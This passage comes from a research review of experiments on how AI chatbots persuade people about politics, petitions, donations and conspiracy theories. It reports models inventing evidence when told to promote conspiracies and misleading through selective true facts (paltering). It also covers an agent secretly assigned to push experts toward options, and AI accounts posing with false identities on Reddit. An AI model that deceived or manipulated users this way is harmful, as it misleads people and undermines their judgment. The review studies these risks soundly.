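Hackenburg and colleagues then counted the checkable factual claims in each conversation, a measure they call information density. They used GPT-4o to do the counting, and its totals agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. Versions of the chatbot that made more claims were more persuasive, and each additional claim was associated with another 0.30 points of persuasion. Information density accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasion across all versions, and 75% among the commercial models.

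The researchers randomised the prompts and the training, not the number of claims. A prompt that asks for evidence may also make replies longer or more confident, and those changes might explain the persuasion. Their later comparison with human persuaders comes closer to testing the effect of the amount of information.

In that comparison, nearly 7,000 people in the UK had typed conversations without being told whether their partner was a human or an AI. Ordinary members of an online panel moved opinion by 4.7 points, professional canvassers by 6.9, and roughly the best tenth of 1,154 panel members in a tournament by 7.2. The strongest human group, 56 competitive debaters, moved it by 8.3 points, compared with about 14 for the chatbots. The debaters included four world champions, chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. Later, 43 of them returned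 and spent eight hours studying their old transcripts alongside what the AI would have said. They then made more claims but did not become significantly more persuasive.

The researchers next limited the chatbot to roughly the debaters' length and speed. It normally wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, whereas the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. Under the limit, the chatbot lost its entire 4.1-point advantage over the coached debaters. Its claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Participants also rated its arguments as weaker and felt that they had learned less, with both ratings falling by about 12 points out of 100. Their enjoyment and sense of being understood fell by only half as much, which suggests that the limit reduced information more than warmth.

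The number of claims can't be the whole explanation. Hackenburg and colleagues report that coaching led debaters to make 1.6 more claims per conversation, a 54% increase, which implies a total of between four and five. The slowed chatbot made more than twice as many and did no better. Perhaps the debaters chose better facts or used each one more effectively.

Chen and colleagues posed a more direct challenge when they reused the prompt that asks for facts and evidence and found no overall benefit. In their second round, the prompt seemed to help Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, which raised support by 20.3 percentage points with it and 17.4 without it. GPT-5 was much less persuasive with the prompt, raising support by 11.0 points compared with 20.4 without it. An older OpenAI model had shown a similar drop in the first round, so the result is unlikely to be due to chance in one sample.

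Chen and colleagues also had a language model rate 4,790 conversations for ten strategies. The use of named sources and numbers was unrelated to how much people's views shifted. Suggestions to act, such as by phoning a representative, were associated with large shifts, and rebuttals with small ones. However, the chatbot may have suggested actions because people already agreed and offered rebuttals because they were resisting. The same problem applies to the manipulative cues that Akbulut and colleagues counted. The ratings also measure something narrower than information density, since a reply can make a dozen checkable claims without naming a source.

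The finding suggests that telling a model to use facts doesn't always make it more persuasive. A model that already gives plenty of evidence may respond by adding more citations and dropping whatever else made it persuasive.

When Lin and colleagues forbade their chatbot to use facts, it became less persuasive. Chen and colleagues object that such a ban may make a model worse at conversation in general. The objection has some merit, because a chatbot that can't mention any facts about a candidate has to be vague, and people may find vagueness unconvincing.

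### Why the more persuasive versions were less accurate

In the 2025 experiments, a model with access to web search scored each claim from 0 to 100 for accuracy, and its scores agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. It rated 81% of claims as more accurate than not. The share was lower for several of the most persuasive versions. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. That version was also about 12.5 percentage points less accurate than its predecessor. Picking the most persuasive draft lowered the open models' accuracy by about two points.

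One likely reason is that the instruction requires more facts than a model can reliably supply. GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when told to use evidence and fewer than 10 otherwise. The first few facts about rail fares are easy to get right, but by the twentieth a model may be generating a percentage that is plausible but wrong. Selecting drafts was another problem, because the second model scored replies only by their predicted effect on opinion and nothing in the procedure penalised a striking falsehood.

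To test whether falsehoods also made the chatbots more persuasive, Hackenburg and colleagues told one large model to fabricate information. It was no more persuasive than when told to use evidence, but this was a weak test because the share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points. Comparing all the versions gives better evidence. For a given total number of claims, versions with more false claims were not more persuasive. In the comparison with human persuaders, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. Together, these results suggest that false claims were about as persuasive as true ones.

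That would explain why accuracy falls even when no one is trying to deceive. If true claims persuade no better than false ones, rewarding a model for persuasion does nothing to keep it accurate. But accuracy doesn't have to fall. Among open models with the same training, the larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate, and training on persuasive conversations raised accuracy by about five points without changing persuasiveness.

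The errors may also favour one side. In the peer review file for *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, by Lin and colleagues, reviewers note that the chatbot for Trump was less accurate than the one for Harris. The political scientists Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai, quoted in Nature Asia (2025), attribute such differences to gaps in the models' knowledge and point out that the differences appear even when a model is told to be truthful.

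### What counts as personalisation

Information about the user added 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5, an increase of about 5%. Earlier work had suggested a much larger increase. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz and colleagues (2024) used ChatGPT to write short messages for people with particular psychological traits, and people were more persuaded by messages that matched their own profile. In *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024) reported a similar advantage for political advertisements that matched a person's personality. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) held live debates in which GPT-4 was more persuasive than human debaters when it was given details such as its opponent's age, gender and political affiliation. But Argyle and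 colleagues found that customised messages were not clearly better than a generic one.

These results conflict less than they seem to, because the researchers compared different things. Matz and colleagues mostly asked people how persuasive they found a message, and people may approve of an advertisement that suits their temperament without changing their view of what it promotes. If that advertisement is compared with one that suits a different temperament, part of its advantage comes from the other one being a poor fit.

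The debates measured change in agreement, but the main comparison was between a human and GPT-4 with personal details about its opponent. That difference combines the effect of the details with any general advantage GPT-4 has over people, and the comparison with expert persuaders suggests that newer models have a large advantage. The effect of the details alone is the difference between GPT-4's results with and without them.

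Hackenburg and colleagues did make that kind of comparison. They gave some chatbots the participant's initial rating and written reasons for it, trained others on conversations labelled with people's demographics and politics, and in a third version used the same data to choose between drafts. None of these methods added more than one point. But even the chatbots without personal information could respond to what participants told them. If a participant said she opposed a new railway because of the noise, any of them could talk about noise. The figure of 0.43 therefore measures how much personal information adds when a chatbot can already respond to the person, and El-Sayed and colleagues would count such responses as personalisation too.

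A profile helps a chatbot persuade people only if different people respond to different arguments. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore take the small effect of using profiles as evidence that such differences are modest in politics. But their profiles recorded opinions, age and party, not loneliness, debt or a tendency to worry. Whether knowing someone's weaknesses would help a chatbot more remains an open question.

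### From opinions to signatures and donations

Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, tested whether chatbots could get people to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign, participants had to go to a separate website, enter their name and email address and agree to receive messages from the organisation behind the petition. Across two experiments with 14,779 people in the UK, a conversation of about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first and 19.7 in the second.

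These effects are much larger than the five- or six-point difference between the chatbots and the cards in the policy studies by Akbulut and colleagues. Much of the gap probably comes from the difference in control groups. In the newer experiments, the control group talked to an AI about a neutral subject and so heard no arguments for the petition.

The chatbot versions that changed opinions most were not the ones that collected the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 versions in the first experiment and 0.18 across eight strategies in the second, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match. These correlations compare chatbots, not people, so someone who changes her mind may still be more likely to sign. They are also imprecise. The second experiment had only eight strategies, which raised signing by a narrow range of 16.2 to 23.7 points, so chance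 could hide a moderate relation.

Of the eight sets of instructions, those to argue with information about the issue were among the best for changing opinions but ranked last for signatures. The versions from which people felt they had learned most also changed opinions most, but this feeling was unrelated to signing. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that persuading people and mobilising them are different tasks. Opinions moved mainly among people who did not already support the petition, while signing rose mainly among supporters, who already had reasons to sign and may have needed only encouragement.

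Some of the strategies resemble tactics in the map by El-Sayed and colleagues. One, which the researchers call commitment escalation, builds from small commitments to larger ones, much like the foot-in-the-door technique, and it raised signing by 20.6 points. Helping people plan when and how to act raised it by 21.2 points, and letting the model mix all the strategies raised it by 23.7. Planning is hardly manipulative, since it helps people do what they already want to do. Anticipated regret and appeals to identity, which were also on the list, could be manipulative or not, depending on what the chatbot said.

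In the donation experiment, the expert persuaders were canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. Compared with a neutral conversation, the canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the chatbot raised it by 21.3 pence. The chatbot had instructions to explain what a donation achieves, so the right kind of information can evidently accompany a large effect on behaviour. The canvassers were typing to strangers instead of talking to them, and may do better in person. When the researchers gave participants another £1 about four and a half months later, neither the chatbot nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much participants donated.

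### Whether persuasion by facts can be manipulation

The claim that chatbots are not manipulating people when they persuade with facts assumes that the facts are true, that they fairly represent the subject and that people can examine them. The claim is stronger for opinions than for signatures, where it hardly applies because factual argument about the issue was the weakest of the eight strategies.

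Many of the chatbots' claims are inaccurate. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that a chatbot combining the most persuasive model, prompt and training would move opinion by 15.9 points, and by 26.1 among people who initially disagreed. It would make 22.5 claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate. That is nearly seven false claims, compared with about one in the average conversation in the experiments. If every claim contributed equally, the false ones would account for almost five of the 15.9 points. At least this part of the effect would meet El-Sayed and colleagues' definition of manipulation if the false claims also made people's decisions worse. However, an honest chatbot might be just as persuasive if it could replace the false claims with true ones.

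A chatbot can also mislead people by selecting which true claims to present. When arguing for a higher minimum wage, it could give accurate figures on poverty and leave out every estimate of lost jobs. A fact-checker who scored its claims one at a time would rate them all accurate. None of the accuracy figures in these experiments measures omissions. Argyle (2025), in *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, writes that the ideal of changing one's mind in response to better arguments works only if people can consider reliable information about many positions. A chatbot instructed to argue one side doesn't give people that range of information.

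A campaign leaflet also presents facts selectively, and most people would call it advocacy. The key is whether readers know it is partisan and can allow for that. Participants in the election experiments knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia. Selective facts are more troubling when they come from an assistant that the user believes is neutral. In the experiments by Rathje and colleagues, for example, people rated sycophantic chatbots as unbiased.

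Even a wary reader may be unable to check a chatbot's claims as fast as they arrive. In the comparison with human persuaders, an unrestricted chatbot made about 37 claims in a conversation of around 14 minutes, or one every 23 seconds. Checking each claim for one minute would take more than twice as long as the conversation. Participants also did not spot the errors unaided. The share of false claims had almost no relation to whether they thought their partner had lied or made things up, and false claims were as strongly associated as true ones with the feeling of having learned a lot.

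Whether that amounts to manipulation depends on why making more claims persuades more people, and Hackenburg and colleagues say they cannot tell from their data. Each claim may add a little weight, as evidence should. A longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that matters to a particular person. Or people may simply be judging by the length of the list, in which case their new opinions should fade faster than if they had thought the claims through. After five to ten months, 14% of the chatbots' effect remained, compared with 5% for the human persuaders, who made far fewer claims. This is only weak evidence against the last explanation, because both remaining effects were so small that the percentages are very uncertain.

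## Experiments on conspiracy beliefs and false claims

The political experiments suggest that false claims persuade about as well as true ones. If so, a chatbot may lead people towards the truth or away from it, depending on its instructions. Conspiracy theories are a better test of this than political opinions because most of the popular theories are false. Many psychologists attribute belief in conspiracy theories to a need for certainty or control, and to motivated reasoning, in which people discount evidence against what they want to believe. If these explanations are right, factual arguments should do little to change believers' minds.

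### Arguing against a conspiracy theory

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they found credible and their evidence for it. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo condensed each description into one sentence, which the person rated from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). Those who rated it 50 or above counted as believers. The chatbot then responded to each believer's evidence over three rounds, which took about eight minutes. A control group talked to the chatbot about firefighters, pets or the American medical system.

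Belief fell by 16.8 points more than in the control group in the first experiment, and by 12.3 points more in the second. In the first, 27.4% of people ended below the midpoint of the belief scale after the chatbot argued with them, compared with 2.4% of the control group. Belief among the people who argued with the chatbot had not changed significantly ten days and two months later. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, by contrast, the shift in political opinions shrank by more than half within a month. Perhaps the difference arises because people keep hearing new arguments about political issues such as taxes and immigration, but rarely hear new arguments for conspiracy theories such as a faked moon landing.

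A professional fact-checker reviewed 128 of the chatbot's claims from a sample of the conversations and rated 127 as true and one as misleading. Among the few participants who had named a real conspiracy, such as MK Ultra, the CIA's secret experiments on people, belief did not fall significantly. This group was too small to prove much, but the result suggests that the chatbot did not weaken true and false beliefs alike.

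The psychologist Robbie Sutton, quoted in Science News' *Talking to a chatbot may weaken someone's belief in conspiracy theories*, objects that most participants still believed their theory afterwards and that the longings behind such beliefs remain. Even so, the lasting drop in belief is hard to reconcile with the idea that evidence doesn't affect believers.

The journal Science later issued an expression of concern about the article. Phelan explains in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the researchers had applied their screening criteria inconsistently and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public data. In the corrected dataset, *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, posted in September 2026, the main analyses include 2,044 believers instead of 2,190. Belief still falls by about 20%, and the drop lasts two months.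 The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch, for *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, that he and his students had reproduced the result in two experiments of their own.

### Arguing for one

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested whether a chatbot could spread conspiracy theories. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a theory they were unsure about and rated it between 25 and 75. The researchers then randomly assigned them to a chatbot that argued either for or against the theory. In three of the experiments, the instructions allowed the chatbot to invent evidence. An automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories as false and 2% as true.

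The table shows the average change in belief, in points. The last column shows what share of the chatbot's claims supporting the theory were false.

| Chatbot | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
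| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |

Unless the researchers told it to be accurate, GPT-4o raised belief in a conspiracy theory when arguing for it about as much as it lowered belief when arguing against it. Its ordinary safeguards made little difference, since the standard model argued for the theory in 97% of conversations when instructed to. The experiments had no control group, so comparing the rise with the fall assumes that belief would otherwise have stayed the same, but the gap of about 25 points between the two groups does not depend on that assumption.

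The chatbot did seem more likely to produce large changes when it argued for the truth. In the first experiment, 16% of people moved at least 40 points when the chatbot argued against their theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it. Part of this difference may come from the scale. People started at 55 on average, and someone who starts at 65 can fall by 40 points but cannot rise by 40.

People also liked the misleading chatbot. In the first experiment, they rated its arguments 4.11 out of 5, compared with 3.84 for the debunking chatbot, and said it gave them more new information. They rated the two about equally unbiased. Trust in AI rose after both kinds of conversation, by 0.52 points on a seven-point scale after the misleading one and 0.37 after the debunking one. As with sycophantic chatbots, people may have liked the misleading chatbot partly because it agreed with them, since they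 had picked theories they found partly credible. However, in an analysis in the same paper that pools all four experiments, the debunking chatbot received the higher ratings. This conflicts with the paper's abstract, so the direction of the difference is less certain than the first two experiments suggest.

### Telling the chatbot to be accurate

In the third experiment, the researchers told standard GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. It remained about as good at reducing belief, but when it argued for a theory, belief rose by only 4.6 points.

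There were two reasons for this drop. In 14.8% of conversations, the chatbot did not argue for the theory, often because it began listing accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. In the others, the chatbot was only 64% as persuasive as the standard model. Costello and colleagues attribute the drop largely to the first reason, but rough arithmetic suggests that weaker arguments mattered at least as much. If only the conversations in which the chatbot argued for the theory were counted, the average rise would have been about 8 points, still well below 11.9.

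The comparison is not randomised, because the researchers recruited a separate sample for this experiment, whose participants were about eleven years younger on average. But debunking worked about equally well in both samples, so age probably does not explain the result.

The remaining rise shows that a true but selective case can still strengthen belief in a conspiracy. For example, a chatbot arguing that the US government staged the attacks of 11 September 2001 can truthfully report that in 1962 American military planners proposed staging attacks to justify a war with Cuba, a plan known as Operation Northwoods. It can leave out that the president rejected the plan, along with all the evidence about who carried out the 2001 attacks. The listener may be reasoning well when she becomes slightly more suspicious, since officials did once consider such a thing. Her mistake is to assume that the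 chatbot has shown her a fair sample of the evidence.

Psychologists use the term "paltering" for creating a false impression with true statements. The transcripts suggest that it is effective. In the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, standard GPT-4o raised belief by 11.5 points, about as much as it did overall. However, those conversations may have concerned more plausible theories, which could also have affected the result. The chatbot told to be accurate still made some false claims, averaging fewer than one per conversation. Telling a chatbot to be accurate therefore removes most invented evidence but does not guarantee an honest conclusion.

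### A model that mostly refused

The fourth experiment also included OpenAI's GPT-5.2. When told to promote a conspiracy theory, with the same permission to invent evidence as the other models, it argued against the theory in 62.5% of conversations and refused in another 15.6%. Belief in the theories fell by 14.0 points on average, and only 3.6% of the model's claims were false.

A developer can evidently build a capable model that resists this kind of instruction, but an operator who wants to mislead people can choose another model. Three of the four models in this experiment usually complied. The instructions were also blatant. GPT-5.2 might resist less if a company asked only for a one-sided case and never mentioned inventing evidence, but the researchers did not test this.

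Among the other three models, the share of false claims had no clear link to how much a model raised belief in the theories. Claude raised belief at least as much as Gemini did, with less than half the share of false claims. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, but the result fits the political experiments.

### Correcting the false belief

To avoid leaving people with false beliefs, the researchers told everyone who had talked to a misleading chatbot that it had probably given them false information. These participants then talked to a new instance of GPT-4o, which was given the first conversation and rebutted each false claim in it. One person's belief that the government uses chemicals sprayed from aircraft to control behaviour had risen from 49 to 99, and fell to 10 after the correction.

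In the first experiment, the correction lowered belief by an average of 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where people had started. Costello and colleagues conclude that it more than undid the effect of the misleading conversation. That may overstate the recovery, because the correction was itself an attempt to persuade. People who talked only to the debunking chatbot ended 12.1 points below their starting level. People whom a chatbot had first misled ended about six points higher than that, and in the second experiment the gap was nearly ten points. The two kinds of conversation had different instructions, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that some of the misleading conversation's effect may have remained.

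The correction also had advantages that ordinary corrections lack. It came within minutes and covered each false claim, and the researchers had already admitted that the chatbot was unreliable. Outside an experiment, people misled by a chatbot may never find out.

### What people would tell others

In the fourth experiment, participants wrote a mock social media post about their theory before and after the conversation and rated how likely they were to share it. After a debunking conversation, the share of people who would post in favour of the theory fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share who would post against it rose by 22.2. After a misleading conversation, the share who would post in favour rose by 8.8 points with Claude, 8.5 with Grok and 4.1 with Gemini, but none of these rises was statistically significant. With GPT-5.2, which mostly argued against the theories, the share fell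 by 20.8 points.

Changes in belief don't explain this gap, because it was just as large among people whose beliefs had not moved towards the chatbot's side. Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more careful about what they say in public, since sharing a falsehood can damage their reputation. Nobody in the study posted anything, though, and people may be less careful on a real platform where their friends already share the theory. The result is also weak evidence about private actions such as refusing a vaccine, which have no audience.

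### What dialogue adds to a list of facts

A chatbot can rebut old conspiracy theories partly because people have spent decades collecting evidence against them. The Star's *Why AI is better than humans at talking people out of their conspiracy theory beliefs* (2024) reports that two researchers who commented on the 2024 experiments asked whether the method would work on a new theory, when few facts are available. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, tested this with 472 people within days of the attempt on Donald Trump's life in July 2024, and with 1,042 people within days of the killing of the political activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. All of them held conspiratorial views about the event. Some talked to a chatbot that argued against those views, some read a list of the facts known so far, and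 some talked to a chatbot about something else.

Compared with an unrelated conversation, the debunking chatbot lowered belief by about 7.0 points after the attempt on Trump and 7.5 after the killing of Kirk. These effects are smaller than those in the 2024 experiments. The chatbot lowered belief by 5.6 and 6.5 points more, respectively, than the list of facts did, so the list itself lowered belief by only about one point.

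When almost nothing was known about the man who shot at Trump, the chatbot relied less on facts and reasoning than it had with older conspiracy theories. It more often stressed how much was still unknown, asked people what evidence would change their minds and pointed them to reliable sources. The conversations did not increase trust in the official explanation, perhaps because there barely was one. Trust did increase in the Kirk experiment, where more facts were available.

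Follow-up surveys gave mixed results. In the Trump experiment, two months later and after a second gunman was found near Trump, people who had talked to the debunking chatbot had about half the odds of saying that the truth would stay hidden from most people. In the Kirk experiment, the conversations had no detectable effect on conspiracy beliefs about a later attack on a church in Michigan, although general conspiracy beliefs were 3.3 points lower. The researchers registered their analysis plan in advance only for the Kirk experiment, so its weaker results deserve more weight.

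Unlike the conversation, the fact list did not address the person's own theory or argue for a conclusion. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) came closer to isolating the effect of dialogue by comparing a full conversation with a single message that answered what the person had written. Among 903 believers, belief fell by 14.6 points after the conversation, 11.8 after the message and 1.4 after an unrelated chat. The message had an estimated 79% of the conversation's effect, with a plausible range of 58% to just over 100%.

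Answering the person's own reasons therefore seems to matter more than having a back-and-forth conversation. Personal information had only a tiny benefit in the political experiments, but personalisation served a different purpose there. Everyone who discussed rail fares needed arguments about rail fares, whereas someone who thinks the moon landing was faked because of the shadows in the photographs needs an explanation of those shadows. To confirm this, researchers would have to compare the tailored message with an equally long, untailored rebuttal of the same theory.

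### Evidence about cognitive biases

*Just the Facts* also reports an experiment in which 1,290 believers talked to different versions of the chatbot. The standard version lowered belief by 10.9 points. The effect was similar when the researchers told people that the chatbot would try to change their minds (9.1 points), presented the conversation as a debate (11.9) or told the chatbot to inform people without trying to persuade them (11.6). The effect fell to 3.8 points only when they told the chatbot to persuade without evidence or reasoned argument. That version used many more stories and analogies, but this more engaging style did not make up for the missing facts.

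Another version had to keep its replies short. It wrote half as many words and made about 18 factual claims per conversation instead of 26, yet it lowered belief by 13.8 points. If each claim added 0.30 points to the effect, as in the political experiments, the shorter version's effect should have been about 2.5 points smaller. This is some evidence that people were not simply responding to the number of claims. But the experiment could reliably detect only differences of more than half the standard effect, so a friendly tone or an appearance of neutrality might still contribute.

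Deference to machines also seems to play a limited part. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, found that the method works even when people think they are talking to a person. In a pooled analysis of three experiments, Costello and colleagues found that people who trusted AI more changed their minds more, but belief still fell by 10.7 points among people with fairly low trust.

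These results count against the idea that chatbots persuade mainly through warmth or apparent authority. But invented facts also worked, so the results do not show that people evaluate facts well. People may have reasoned soundly from claims they could not check during the conversation, or they may have used a shortcut, such as taking specific details as a sign that a speaker knows the subject. The experiments cannot distinguish these explanations because none deliberately triggered or blocked a particular bias. A further experiment could give some participants time and a search engine before they rated the theory again. If false claims then had no effect but true ones still did, the problem would be a lack of opportunity to check rather than an inability to judge evidence.

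It is also unknown how long a false belief from a chatbot lasts, because the researchers corrected it within minutes. They could measure persistence over two months only for beliefs that had become more accurate. Because they recruited people who were unsure, they did not test whether a chatbot can convert a firm sceptic or make a committed believer more extreme. A single conversation of five or ten minutes also provides little evidence about the delusions that some users have reportedly developed while talking to a chatbot for weeks.

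## Whether people notice the influence and whether warnings reduce it

People can correct for a chatbot's bias only if they suspect it. Whether people notice also matters to the definition, because Susser and colleagues call influence manipulation only when it is hidden. In experiments so far, people often rated sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and rarely spotted false claims in political conversations. But most participants were members of the public discussing subjects outside their expertise, and professionals working in their own field might do better.

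Older research on human judgment gives some reason to doubt that people notice when they are being influenced. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes an experiment in which researchers altered the listing prices of homes and showed the listings to estate agents and students. The agents had seven to nine years of experience on average, but the false prices swayed them as much as they swayed the students. The students admitted that the price had influenced them, while the agents largely denied it and said they had relied on the property's features and their professional judgment.

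### Analysts working with a biased agent

Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes a randomised trial by Amaç Herdağdelen, Hailey Joren and Alex Tamkin, in which 50 professional analysts did a statistical analysis with Claude Code, an AI agent. An AI agent uses a language model to carry out tasks, such as writing and running code, as well as to converse. According to Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*, the analysts were experienced in working out cause and effect from data. They had to evaluate an advice programme at a fictional farming cooperative and recommend whether to extend or end it.

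The analysts had to decide how to measure productivity, how to compare farms, which farms to include and how to weight the data. Each decision had two defensible options. The Insider's *Аналитики в 86% случаев принимали решение, к которому их подталкивал ИИ-агент* gives the example of productivity, which could mean the harvest per hectare or the harvest per unit of cost. For each decision, the researchers chose at random which option the agent would favour, and did not tell the analysts that it would favour one. The agent had to argue for its option without distorting the data, and to change its position if the evidence went against it. The experiment therefore tested whether experts notice honest but one-sided advice.

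The analysts chose the agent's option in 86% of decisions. The Ukrainian news site OBOZ.UA reports 92% for the measure of productivity, 90% for the weighting, 82% for the method of comparison and 81% for the choice of farms. Because the agent's side was random, analysts who ignored it would have agreed with it about half the time, even if they all preferred harvest per hectare. If analysts adopted the agent's option in some decisions and chose independently in the rest, they would have to adopt it in 72% of decisions to produce 86% agreement, since they would agree by chance in half of the remaining 28%.

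Some analysts had already expressed a preference before the agent made its case. They changed their choice in 60% of cases when the agent argued for the other option, compared with 6% when it agreed with them. Few would therefore have changed their minds without the agent's opposition.

The agent had less influence on the final recommendation. Mediafax reports that 54% of analysts recommended extending the programme when the agent favoured this, compared with 36% when it did not. TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic* reports that the effect on the recommendation as a whole was not statistically significant in the main analysis, even though the researchers used a one-tailed test, which looks for an effect only in the expected direction and so makes such an effect easier to detect. By this stage the analysts had numerical results and a productivity improvement threshold of 3–4%, so they had less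 room for judgment. But the agent could also have influenced the recommendation earlier, by affecting the choices that produced those results.

Anthropic's researchers gave the agent strong preferences so that they could measure the effect, and they tested only one task and one model, Claude Opus 4.8. An agent without a secret assignment might mention the merits of both options, in which case the 86% figure would be too high for ordinary work.

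### Whether the analysts knew

When the analysts explained their choices afterwards, 77% used the agent's arguments in at least one answer, sometimes almost word for word. Only 15% said where the arguments came from. This is weak evidence that they were unaware of the influence, because people may see no need to credit software for an argument they find convincing.

Of the analysts who answered the final questionnaire, 52% said that the recommendation reflected their own judgment more than the agent's. OBOZ.UA reports that the agent had influenced these analysts about as much as the others, so their impressions were a poor guide to its influence. However, with only about 25 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference. Many of the other analysts recognised that the agent had played a large part in the recommendation.

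TecnoAndroid objects that following a sound argument does not mean giving up one's intellectual autonomy. This is fair, because the agent's arguments were honest and either option was reasonable. Under El-Sayed and colleagues' definition, the experiment shows manipulation only if the one-sided advice misrepresented the choice and made the analysts' decisions worse. The analysts could see the agent's arguments and could have asked for counterarguments, but they did not know that the agent had taken its side before looking at the data. Knowing that would have given them a good reason to ask.

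The experiment also doesn't show whether experts would reject a bad option. This matters because language models can suggest bad options even when nobody has told them to mislead anyone. In *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, Zhang and Coston (2026) asked 11 language models to write code that predicts risk from past records, including records of calls to a child welfare hotline. An agency needs to know which children would be in danger if nobody investigated. But many children in the records received an investigation and services that may have protected them, so a simple predictive model would label similar children as low-risk. Without a hint, none of the six older language models wrote code that dealt with this problem in the child welfare task, and the five newer ones did so in 23% of their replies. In another 57%, the newer models mentioned the problem but did not solve it in the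 code. An analyst who accepted such a model's choice of what to predict would adopt a serious mistake.

Wrong suggestions can also make people more confident. TecnoAndroid describes five experiments by Walter Quattrociocchi, Chiara Marcoccia and Valerio Capraro, in which 3,132 people answered difficult questions and could always say "I don't know". When an AI offered deliberately wrong suggestions, people chose that option much less often. Their accuracy fell to about a third of its level without AI, while their confidence nearly doubled. Paying people for correct answers and penalising wrong ones reduced the effect only slightly.

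The Anthropic researchers propose asking experts for their view before the agent gives a recommendation. This would record what the expert originally thought, but it may not make the expert much more independent, since the analysts who had expressed a preference often abandoned it anyway. The researchers also suggest having the agent present the arguments for both options. Comparing that agent with the one-sided version would show how much of the influence came from what the agent left out.

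These remedies matter beyond any single analysis because several research teams using a model with the same preference may reach the same conclusion and treat their agreement as independent confirmation.

### A covert experiment on Reddit

The analysts at least knew they were working with an AI. In April 2025, the moderators of r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to challenge it, revealed that University of Zurich researchers had secretly posted AI-written comments there for several months. Some accounts claimed relevant personal experience, including one that posed as a sexual assault survivor and another as a trauma counsellor. The researchers also tailored some comments using another model's estimates of the poster's age, gender and politics.

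The moderators objected that nobody had consented to the experiment and that the forum's rules forbade undisclosed AI comments. The researchers replied that they had reviewed the comments for harmful content, and that the experiment would not have been realistic if users had known about it. Realism has scientific value, since people in a laboratory know they are being studied, but it does not explain why the accounts needed false life histories. Users who sought a frank conversation about sexual violence had a strong claim not to be told invented experiences.

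According to a draft of the results, the AI comments changed people's minds several times as often as human comments did. The researchers then decided not to publish, so the claim never went through peer review. Forum users mark comments that have changed their view, but the comparison is weak because the human commenters used as the benchmark chose which posts to answer and how much effort to make. The results also cannot separate the effect of good arguments from the effect of lying about who was making them, because the AI comments used invented biographies and a reader may reasonably give weight to what a trauma counsellor says about trauma.

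### Knowing the source and knowing the aim

People can discount a message if they understand what its author is trying to do. This is the central idea of the persuasion knowledge model, which Marian Friestad and Peter Wright proposed in 1994. According to the model, people gradually learn how salespeople, advertisers and others try to influence them, and use this knowledge when they recognise an attempt. For example, a customer may enjoy a shop assistant's compliment on her coat until she notices that the assistant compliments every customer and recognises it as a sales technique.

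Forewarning means telling people, before a message arrives, that someone intends to persuade them, which position that person will argue for, or both. People warned early enough can prepare counterarguments.

A "written by AI" label reduces the influence less than a warning that reveals the chatbot's aim, because the label identifies only the source. The same chatbot might compare investment funds fairly for one company and promote the most expensive fund for another, depending on the system prompt. A customer who knows she is talking to a machine still doesn't know which kind of advice she is getting. She may even assume the advice is impartial because it comes from a machine.

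Qazinform's *AI warning labels do not work* describes a PNAS Nexus study in which researchers from Stanford University and other institutions showed 1,601 Americans AI-written arguments on policies such as importing drugs and paying college athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI system had written the argument, told others that a human policy expert had, and gave the rest no information about the author. Support for the policies shifted by nearly 10 percentage points on average, with no meaningful difference between the groups. More than 90% of those who saw a label believed it, so disbelief in the labels does not explain the result. The labels also did not significantly affect how accurate people thought the argument was or whether they intended to share it.

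The article's headline is too broad. The labels contained no warning, and describing the AI system as "expert" may have given it authority that a plain label would not. Participants also read fixed messages, so the study does not directly test labels on chatbots. But its results are consistent with the dialogue experiments, in which people changed their minds about as much whether they thought a person or an AI was replying. Under rules that require AI labels, such as those in the EU's AI Act, people may learn where a message came from without finding it less persuasive.

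### A short warning about motives

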